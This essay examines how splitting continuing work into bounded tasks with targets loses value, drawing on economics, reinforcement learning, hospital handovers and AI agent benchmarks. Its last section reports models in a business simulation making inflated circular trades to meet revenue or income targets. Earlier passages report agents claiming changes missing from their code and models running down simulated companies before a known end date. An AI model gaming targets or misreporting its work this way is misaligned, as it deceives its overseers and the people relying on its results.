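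One of the best-known examples, New York taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a daily target, is weaker than it looks. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which drivers seemed to do this, which would explain why taxis are scarce on rainy days, when drivers would reach the target early. But when the economist Henry Farber later analyzed records of all the city's taxi trips over five years, he found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more. Rain didn't raise their hourly earnings, so drivers reaching their targets early couldn't explain the shortage.

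### Why the best bonus may be zero

Targets can do harm even if everyone is honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows this with a model of a worker who divides attention between measured and unmeasured work. The model is about pay, but it also applies when an organization rewards people for the measurable part of a mission.

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. The builder is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. Let the value of the week's work, in hundreds of euros, be $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$, where $t_1$ is the hours spent on care and $t_2$ the hours spent on speed. Twenty hours of each produce a value of $\sqrt{20 \times 20} = 20$, or €2,000.

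Now the homeowner adds a bonus for speed. Only hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder spends no time on care. The value falls to zero, even if the builder works 50 hours instead of 40. In this model the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even though speed is valuable and the homeowner can measure it.

This extreme result requires two assumptions: the builder finds all hours equally tiring, whatever they are spent on, and a job done without care is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases, which they apply to teachers. Standardized tests measure basic skills ($t_1$) but not curiosity or creative thinking ($t_2$). The best bonus per unit of measured work is

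$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

$B_1$ is the value of a little more measured teaching, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured teaching. The $C$ terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort changes, and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured teaching lost for each extra unit of measured teaching. In the denominator, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the random error in the test. Both reduce the bonus, because a bonus based on a noisy test makes the teacher's income depend on luck.

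For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, $r$ is 0 and the denominator is 1. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth €10, an extra hour on creative thinking is worth €12, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from creative thinking. The best bonus is $10 - 12 \times 0.5 = 4$ euros. If the creative hour is worth €20, the best bonus is zero, and above that it is negative. If each extra hour on basic skills instead added half an hour of creative thinking, the best bonus at the original €12 would be $10 + 12 \times 0.5 = 16$ euros.

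Some business practices fit the model. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Such a bonus could lead managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. Franchisees own their restaurants, so they bear any loss in that value themselves. As the model predicts, home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, but Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this may be because homeowners often change the design.

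Their remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A school could have one teacher for basic skills, who gets a bonus for test results, and another for creative thinking, who gets a fixed wage. The first teacher then can't earn more by taking time from creative thinking. This helps only if the tasks can be separated, and a builder, for example, can't leave all the care to a colleague.

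### When specific goals help

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades collecting evidence that people perform better with specific, challenging goals than when told to do their best. Ordóñez and colleagues accept that hundreds of experiments, with thousands of participants on four continents, support this, but they disagree with Locke and Latham about how serious the side effects are. Locke and Latham replied that these critics had relied too heavily on anecdotes.

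In 1975 Latham and James Baldes reported a field study of drivers who hauled logs for a timber company. When the company asked them to do their best, they loaded their trucks to about 60 percent of the legal weight limit. The company then set a goal of 94 percent, with no extra pay, and within a few months the loads exceeded 90 percent.

The company wanted little from loading beyond a full truck, and the legal limit ruled out overloading, the most obvious way to overdo it. The proofreading task had two parts, and the specific goal covered only one. Both results are consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding a task draws effort toward it. Whether the organization gains depends on what that effort would otherwise have produced. Locke and Latham limit their claim to people who are committed to a goal, able to reach it and free of conflicting goals. A teacher who has to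 choose between test practice and creative thinking doesn't meet the last condition.

Adding a target for the neglected part doesn't always solve the problem. Gilliland and Landis gave people goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work on a stock-selection task. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

Specific goals can also interfere with learning. In a simulation of air traffic control, people who were still learning the job did worse when they had a performance target. For unfamiliar work, Locke and Latham recommend a learning goal, such as finding four ways to sequence the arriving planes. That goal is just as easy to check and finish, but it directs effort toward finding a good method before anyone sets a performance target.

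## What is lost when continuing work is divided into separate tasks?

A manager can divide a mission into projects that all meet sensible targets and still get a worse result than the same effort could have produced. Reinforcement learning researchers can show exactly how this happens, because they often divide a large task into smaller ones that are easier to learn.

### The best way out of a room

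In the options framework of Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, a subtask consists of the states in which it can begin, a policy for carrying it out, and a termination condition. For example, "leave the room" could be a subtask that ends when a robot goes through either of two doors. Suppose the robot is heading to a charging station elsewhere in the building and loses a point for every step.

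| | Steps to the door | Steps from there to the charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Door B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the subtask's score counts only steps inside the room, the robot learns to use door A and takes 15 steps in total instead of 9. This happens even though the subtask has a clear end and a checkable result, and the robot performs it perfectly.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Thomas Dietterich uses a similar maze to distinguish two standards. A policy is recursively optimal if the agent does each subtask as well as possible, given how it does the smaller subtasks within it. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward possible under the division into subtasks. Choosing door A is recursively optimal, and choosing door B is hierarchically optimal.

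The division can also rule out the best policy. In Dietterich's taxi example, the taxi can't pick anyone up during the subtask of driving to a location. So a taxi with room for two passengers would have to drive past the second passenger on its way to the first. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that an agent can still learn the best policy if it may choose single actions as well as whole subtasks, but the extra choices may slow its learning.

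The robot will choose door B if the subtask's score includes what each exit is worth later:

$$\text{score} = -n + \tilde{R}(\text{exit})$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps taken in the room, and $\tilde{R}$ is −12 for door A and −4 for door B, so the scores are −15 and −9. But somebody has to supply the values of $\tilde{R}$, which requires knowing how the robot will complete the rest of the journey. Dean and Lin devised a method that starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It finds the hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly can take as long as solving the undivided problem. Dietterich usually had the programmer set the values by hand, with 0 for a desired ending and a penalty such as −100 for any other.

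Another solution is to include the robot's destination in the subtask. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a programmer can give a subtask only the facts about the wider situation that affect it. The disadvantage is that "leave the room on the way to the charger" works for only one journey, while "leave the room" works for any. Dietterich accepted the weaker standard partly because subtasks that ignore their context are easier to reuse. The same trade-off applies to AI services. A translation service that isn't given its clients' purposes can serve everyone, but it may translate an advertisement as literally as a contract.

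A badly chosen termination condition can cause worse problems than a long detour. Suppose the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the charger or leaves the room. From most places a door is nearer than the charger, so the robot goes back through the door. The first subtask then sends it into the second room again. Each subtask succeeds every time, but the robot never reaches the charger. Counting only reaching the charger as success fixes this mistake, but Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

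### What happens after the end

A time limit can have the same effect as a door, because the agent's score doesn't count anything that happens beyond it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can wait, for no reward, or jump, for 1 point. After jumping, it is stuck in a trap where it loses a point at every further step. If the task really ends at a known time, the best policy is to wait until the last moment and jump. If the work continues, the agent should never jump, because with the discount of 0.99 used earlier, jumping is worth $1 - 99 = -98$ points.

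Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot by rewarding it for hopping forward. They gave it 300 steps and let it see how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". This works well in a 300-step race, but it leaves the robot on the floor when it is supposed to keep going.

When work continues past the time limit, Pardo and colleagues treat the limit as truncation and also credit the agent with the estimated value of the state it has reached. A robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The method depends on good estimates, so the agent needs experience of the states it may reach later.

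A short horizon also changes which goals seem worthwhile. In another of their examples, an agent has three steps to reach a goal worth 20 points or one worth 50, and loses 1 point for each move. An agent that treats the limit as the end of the task goes for the closest goal, and stays still if neither is within reach. An agent that treats the limit as an interruption heads for the 50-point goal even when it can't get there in time. Similarly, a team on a three-month contract has little reason to begin an improvement that takes six months.

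This loss is hard to separate from the safety benefit of a deadline. A system whose score stops at noon has no incentive to resist a shutdown at noon, but it also has no incentive to leave things in good order. If the score also includes the value of the state it leaves behind, the score depends on what happens after noon, and some of the incentive to interfere returns. A client can recover part of what is lost by inspecting the work at the end, as a car-rental firm checks the fuel tank. The system then only has to pass the inspection, so the client must anticipate what will matter later, and anything the client forgets to inspect is unprotected.

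### Handovers between people

Telling a worker what will matter later doesn't help if that information is lost when another worker takes over. Hospitals have studied this problem because they divide a patient's continuous care into shifts. Many now use I-PASS, a handover checklist whose letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action items, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

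According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handover program in nine residency programs, where newly qualified doctors train, in the United States and Canada. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and preventable adverse events (harm that better care would have avoided) fell by 30 percent. These figures show how much a better handover can help, but not how patients would have done with no handover at all, which can't be tested because doctors need sleep.

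The benefit may not be as large everywhere. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* questions whether more experienced physicians will keep using the checklist. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers over 18 months. Eight of the nine targeted elements improved notably, but readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots didn't change significantly. Such events may be too rare, or depend too little on handovers, for a study of that size to detect a difference.

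Ought, a research organization, tested a much more extreme division to learn whether people could solve hard problems by breaking them into pieces that someone can do without knowing the wider context. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems for ten minutes each. Each programmer was new to the problem and inherited the previous programmer's notes and code.

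The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough to solve 32. The comparison is rough, since the players were inexperienced at relays and many problems received only a few turns. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that the relay was "probably less efficient".

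Forty-one people worked on one problem in turn without finding a one-line bug, probably because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand both the problem and the code. One player recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Somebody had to understand the problem to identify that job, but the next player could do it without that understanding.

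Ought (2020) also tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it, and supported it with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, and the claim passed only if every step seemed valid. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true.

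With the more detailed arguments, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Their accuracy was 69 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave between 55 and 67 percent.

Some errors occurred because no single step contained the information needed to avoid them. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. Quotations from a review called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Readers of the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. The judges could therefore evaluate each piece reasonably and still get the wrong answer.

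### Handovers between AI agents

An AI agent that takes over unfinished work also needs a good record. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points during 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave another agent the partly changed files, either alone or with one of three kinds of record of what had happened. The first agent always used the model Qwen, and the second used Qwen, Gemma or Devstral. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with a working solution and the median number of events (the second agent's actions and the responses to them).

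| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Files and full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and notes with fixed headings | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

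The records saved a lot of work. Without a record, an agent had to find out again what its predecessor had changed, tested and ruled out. The effect on success was smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma the gains from notes could have been due to chance. The success rates include 61 cases in which the problem was already solved at the interruption and the second agent only had to avoid breaking the solution. Of the 110 cases in which work remained, agents with only the files solved 14 to 24 percent, and those with the most helpful record solved 24 to 28 percent.

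A record was most needed after a failed test, because the files show the current code but not that an obvious fix has already failed. In these cases, the best record raised Devstral's success rate by 19.4 percentage points.

### Dividing work among several agents

Agents working at the same time also have to keep track of each other's changes. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two could message each other. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

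When the two agents could message each other, their changes were less likely to conflict, but their success rate didn't rise significantly. They could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues attributed 42 percent of the 50 failed runs they examined to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but didn't account for the partner's work. Another 32 percent came from broken promises, such as an agent reporting a change that was missing from its code.

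In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Four agents form six pairs that may need to coordinate, while two agents form one. If each extra agent also added a feature, success would have fallen somewhat anyway, because more parts had to work. But if features succeeded independently at the per-feature rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have been about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four, which is a smaller drop than the one measured.

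These results come from late-2025 models and tasks that the researchers designed to overlap, so they probably exaggerate how much is lost when ordinary work is divided now. But the problem persists. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study from November, found that efficiency doesn't rise in proportion to the number of agents, and recommends a fixed team structure to limit communication overhead.

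### Building on earlier work

In software that lasts for years, the code that satisfies one request becomes the starting point for the next. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program, then repeatedly extends its own code to meet new requirements. At each stage it sees the code but not the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and later requires support for several other languages, so an agent that built Python into every part of the tool has to rewrite much of it.

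No agent got through every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8 percent of the stages. A stage counts only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make the later stages fail. When only the tests for the new request are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent. Newer models have improved only slightly by the stricter standard. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*, where GPT-6 Astra has the highest rate, at 16.3 percent.

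Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated, which they call erosion. It rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, as agents kept adding special cases to the same functions. It rose in 53 percent of the histories of 473 human-written projects. The comparison isn't exact, since each stage of an agent's run adds a whole feature, while a human programmer's update may be tiny. But the agents' code was also about twice as eroded as the human code on average.

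Targets tend to crowd out unmeasured work such as keeping code tidy. The benefits of tidy code also appear after a task ends, because a tangled function passes today's tests but makes next month's request harder. Telling agents to avoid bad habits made their code cleaner at the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse. For GPT-5.5, the instruction lowered erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but also lowered the strict success rate from 14.8 to 9.2 percent.

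*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in changes to real projects. It reconstructed 98 pieces of work, and the order in which they depend on each other, from the histories of seven open-source projects. Leading models that scored over 80 percent on isolated tasks scored at most 38 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. They kept adding new features at a steady rate but increasingly broke old ones, and uncorrected errors spread to later work.

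Neither benchmark shows how much of the decline comes from forgetting earlier decisions and how much from failing to plan for later ones. The distinction matters because better notes would help only with forgetting.

### When dividing costs little

Herbert Simon described the favorable case for dividing work in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962): a nearly decomposable system, in which the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, the others affect it only through totals or averages. A company's accountants, for example, need to know the value of the stock in the warehouse each month, but not which shelf each box is on.

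A little algebra shows why this makes division cheap. Suppose one team chooses $x$, another chooses $y$, and the value of the whole is

$$V(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) + c(x,y)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the values of the separate parts and $c$ is the effect of how they fit together. If each team does the best it can on its own part and ignores $c$, the loss can't be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values of $c$. Neither team could have gained more from its own part, so a joint plan can do better only through $c$.

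In the robot's building, $c$ is the number of steps left after the door, which is 12 from door A and 4 from the other door, so the loss can't exceed the difference of 8. The actual loss is 6, because door A saves 2 steps inside the room. If the remaining distances were 5 and 4, the difference would be 1, and door A, the nearest, would be the best choice.

Simon also explained why division can be worth some loss. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and have to stop whenever a customer calls. One builds each watch in a single run, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and then joins ten larger groups into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, the first watchmaker handles about 2.3 million parts for every finished watch and the second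 about 1,200. Dividing work into tasks that each produce a usable result protects finished work from later failures in the same way.

Recent experiments with AI agents fit Simon's account. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organizing several, using the same tools and amount of computing, across 260 combinations of model, organization and task. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into fairly separate questions. But every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent on a planning game in which each step constrains later ones.

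Checking the pieces before combining them also helped. Kim and colleagues measured error amplification of 17.2 times for agents that worked independently, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Their statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in scores, so it can't reliably predict how well a team will do. It was better at identifying the best way to organize the work, which it did for 87 percent of the cases they had held back for testing.

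Dividing nearly decomposable work into separate tasks is less safe when the work never ends, because weak interactions between the parts can add up. For example, each small change to a program can make the next one a little harder. A division that does almost no harm over a week may therefore need regular review if it lasts for years, and the reviewer has to look at more than one part.

### Do the hardest tasks separate?

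In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo argued that many complex tasks don't divide easily, such as the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression changed as he wrote and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay.

Ngo accepted that a very capable system might have distinct parts, but he objected to requiring people to specify those parts or even understand how they connect. Machine-learning systems that learned their own internal representations were already outperforming systems with hand-designed ones, and he expected learned ways of dividing a task to outperform hand-designed ones too. He also noted that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of their work. If many services need the same abilities,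 it may be more efficient to combine those services in one system.

Drexler answers that organizations already divide this kind of work. No single person could design an airliner, so companies split the job among teams that exchange drawings, specifications and test results. This approach produces working airliners, and people can read what the teams send each other.

This shows that some very complex work can be divided, but organizations had no choice about dividing it. An airliner takes more hours of work than one person has, so every manufacturer has the drawbacks of dividing the job, and none loses business to a rival that avoids them. An AI system with a large enough memory might not have that limit. Organizations also divide work less strictly than Ought's experiments did. Engineers on an airliner know that they are building an airliner, and they can ask other teams questions. The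 example is better evidence for services that share plenty of context than for services that each see only their own piece.

Ngo's prediction about general systems has held up well, since a single language model now does many jobs that Drexler expected to go to separate services. Ngo's claim about readable divisions is harder to assess. On long jobs, even a single model often works from summaries and notes that an earlier run wrote in ordinary language. KC and Budathoki's results suggest that such notes can be short without losing much. With Qwen, an agent that received notes with fixed headings succeeded 1.7 percentage points less often than one that received the full log, and its opening prompt was typically about a ninth as long. But people can read the full log too, so the experiment didn't test the alternative Ngo had in mind, a system that learns to pass on information in a form nobody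 can read.

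## Can a company be run as a series of bounded tasks?

Much of a company's work already consists of tasks with a clear end. An accountant pays an invoice, a manager fills a vacancy and a software team releases a new version, and somebody can check each result soon afterwards. Pricing, reputation and strategy have no such end, and each limits what the company can do about the others. Customers who pay more expect better quality, which costs money that could have gone on advertising, and advertising brings in fewer people if existing customers are complaining.

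A chief executive can still hand out finite jobs such as "raise revenue by 5 percent this quarter". But a price rise might achieve that within a month and then drive customers away over the following year. Somebody has to decide which jobs to start, in what order, and how much harm each is allowed to do to the rest of the company. Since 2025, researchers have been giving that role to language models, mostly in simulations.

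### Simulated companies

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run an imaginary software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large clients, and its score is the cash in hand on the last day. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Customers subscribe only if the product seems good enough for the price. The model can't see how satisfied they are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints.

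Each model had three attempts, and 25 of the 48 attempts ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any attempt with more than the starting balance. In their best attempts, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million, but GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two. A simple program with fixed prices and a fixed target market finished with $15.8 million, more than any model. The comparison favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions in the same simulated market and picked the best. The program also used the simulator's table of which advertising works best for each group of customers, which the models had to discover.

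Other simulations use different businesses. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the model runs online shops and negotiates with suppliers. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), it chooses contracts for a startup and assigns staff to them. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, in which the model acts as a chief financial officer. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), it runs a coffee roaster that trades with five other AI-run firms.

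| Simulation | Length | Models | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | 16 | Cash | 3 models beat their starting cash in their best run |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 18 | Money in the bank or on its way there | 15 models beat their starting money on average; 10 of 90 runs went bankrupt |
| YC-Bench | 1 year | 12 | Cash | 3 models consistently beat their starting cash |
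| EnterpriseArena | 132 months | 11 | Company's valuation, if it survives | 16 percent of runs survived |
| CoffeeBench | 90 days | 8 | Net income | 5 models beat a rule-based program |

These success rates depend heavily on how hard the designers made each market. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from their simulation, the task became much easier. Results also depend on the program around the model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both earned less when they worked through the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, where they took fewer actions per simulated day.

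In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models run a shop that trades across borders, and 51 percent of the runs lost money. The best expert-designed strategy earned more than twice the best model's average, using only information also available to the models.

Developers have since replaced most of the leading models in these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in YC-Bench in April 2026, turning $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million, but it came ninth in E-Commerce Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol led that test, turning ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1.43 million. CoffeeBench, from November, has the newest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with average earnings of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577. None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

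### Noticing that something needs doing

Models often handled the individual jobs competently but failed at deciding when to do them. In E-Commerce Bench, the platform holds money from a sale for nine days, then moves it to an online wallet, where it stays until the model withdraws it. The run ends if the bank account is overdrawn ten mornings in a row. Across all runs, the account was overdrawn on 177 mornings, and on 66 of them the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall. Withdrawing money is a tightly bounded task, but the model had to notice that the account needed it.

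Models also neglected their prices. Nine of the 18 changed prices fewer than three times a year on average, even though the seasons, promotions and the shop's reputation kept changing demand.

Some of these failures may come from poor memory. E-Commerce Bench deletes the oldest parts of a long conversation, but lets the model keep up to 20 notes. Fan and colleagues found that the models used only 2.1 percent of their actions on these notes. About a third of their searches for products and suppliers repeated an earlier search in the same run. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices over the year when they reordered an item from an honest supplier. Fan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten the earlier prices or had failed to learn from them.

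In YC-Bench, the model sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written on a scratchpad. About a third of the clients secretly enlarge a job after the model accepts it, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. A model that doesn't write down who these clients are will probably work for them again. Failing to spot these clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies, and use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success. A more capable model may both take better notes and make better decisions, so this doesn't prove that the notes caused the success.

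YC-Bench also rewards investing in a client's trust, which no single contract would justify. Each completed job builds trust with that client, which can eventually halve the work on later jobs for them, but it slightly reduces trust with every other client. It also raises the wages of the staff who did it. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early. Others spread their work across many clients and never earned the reduction in work, so their companies declined as wages rose. A company can therefore complete one contract after another and still be heading for bankruptcy.

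Even finite tasks can compete for time. Each month, the finance chief in EnterpriseArena can close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. Closing the books gives an accurate picture of the company but uses up a month that could have been spent seeking funding. Any money raised takes another one to six months to arrive.

### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have also had Claude run real shops. In their first trial, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock and set the prices for a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic reports that an employee questioned the shop's 25 percent staff discount because almost all its customers were staff. Claude announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again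 within days. It met the achievement goal of announcing the change but not the maintenance goal of keeping to it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's second phase, run by Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, largely eliminated weeks with losses. The newer models had better tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Anthropic considers this procedure one of the most effective changes, but it also changed the models and tools, so their effects are hard to separate. The shop still needed a lot of human help. For example, Claude was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future onion delivery until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts.

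Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which both gave up an item's full price. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. Another agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division between its job and the shopkeeper's.

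In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where a Claude-based manager called Luna supervises human staff. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Dismissing an employee is a bounded task, but Luna had trouble with monitoring attendance, which has no clear end.

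The shop's finances are harder to interpret. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. But Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If that is its purpose, its owner may accept the losses. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a better start for a Stockholm café run by another of Andon Labs' AI agents, but it covers only the first two weeks, when many customers may have come out of curiosity.

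### A closing date and one number

The simulations turn running a company into a bounded task by setting an end date and judging the result by one number. Fan and colleagues call running a business a continuing task, but their simulation stops after a year, and the model has this information. On the last day, anything the number leaves out is therefore worth nothing in the simulation.

E-Commerce Bench's score doesn't count stock or reputation. A shop that ends the year with ¥500,000, an empty warehouse and angry customers scores higher than one with ¥450,000, stock worth ¥100,000 and an excellent reputation, although almost any buyer would pay more for the second. The score also doesn't show how a company earned its money. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most, but 18 percent of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers, and it ranked sixteenth of 18 at avoiding them.

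Other designers try to put a value on the company's final condition. Business Arena counts leftover stock at a discount, and EnterpriseArena scores the company's valuation. This reduces the incentive to run the company down, but someone has to choose a formula that includes everything that will matter later.

Some models ran their companies down in CEO-Bench. In its best attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 switched to what Chen and colleagues call "harvesting" and lost all of its customers well before that day. Claude Fable 5 still had about 7,000 customers on day 469, but in its cash forecast for the remaining weeks, spending on operations fell from $35,000 a week to $7,000. Those customers count toward the score only through what they pay before day 500.

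This looks like preparation for the closing date, but the date may not fully explain it. Claude Opus 4.8 lost its customers too early for the date to be the cause, and Chen and colleagues didn't run a version without a known end. They did run a 50-day version, in which no model finished above its starting balance, and they take this as evidence that models are also weak at short-term goals. But a new company has to spend before it earns, and 50 days may be too short for that spending to pay off. In its best 500-day attempt, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30.

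E-Commerce Bench shows a different kind of late failure. The model failed to ship orders on time most often in the first two weeks and the last two. Shipping an order immediately adds its revenue to the final score, so leaving it unshipped would usually have lowered the score. The missed shipments in the last two weeks therefore look more like neglect than a plan to exploit the deadline.

### Inflating sales to meet a target

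In the main CoffeeBench test, where models tried to maximize net income, no tested model traded with the rival roaster or messaged it. Sugiura and colleagues then ran 30-day tests in which both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced. No model had reached that revenue in 30 days without a target. The instructions said profit was irrelevant and left the method entirely to the model.

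On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, suggested reaching the target by having the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue without selling anything to a real customer, and end up with the same amount of coffee. Auditors call this a circular trade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused because the sales would have "no real economic substance", though other models were more willing.

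Sugiura and colleagues also tried a target of $8,000 in net income, which is revenue minus costs. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which GPT-6 Astra and the rival made an inflated circular trade.

| Model running the rival | Revenue target | Income target | Income target, with stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
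| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Circular trades can inflate income because accountants don't treat stock as a cost until the company uses or sells it. In one run, each roaster sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. The coffee had cost about $7, so each recorded a profit of almost $12,000, and the kilogram it had bought stayed on its books as stock worth $12,000. One roaster then turned down real orders from shops because filling them would have used up the $12,000 kilogram and made it a cost.

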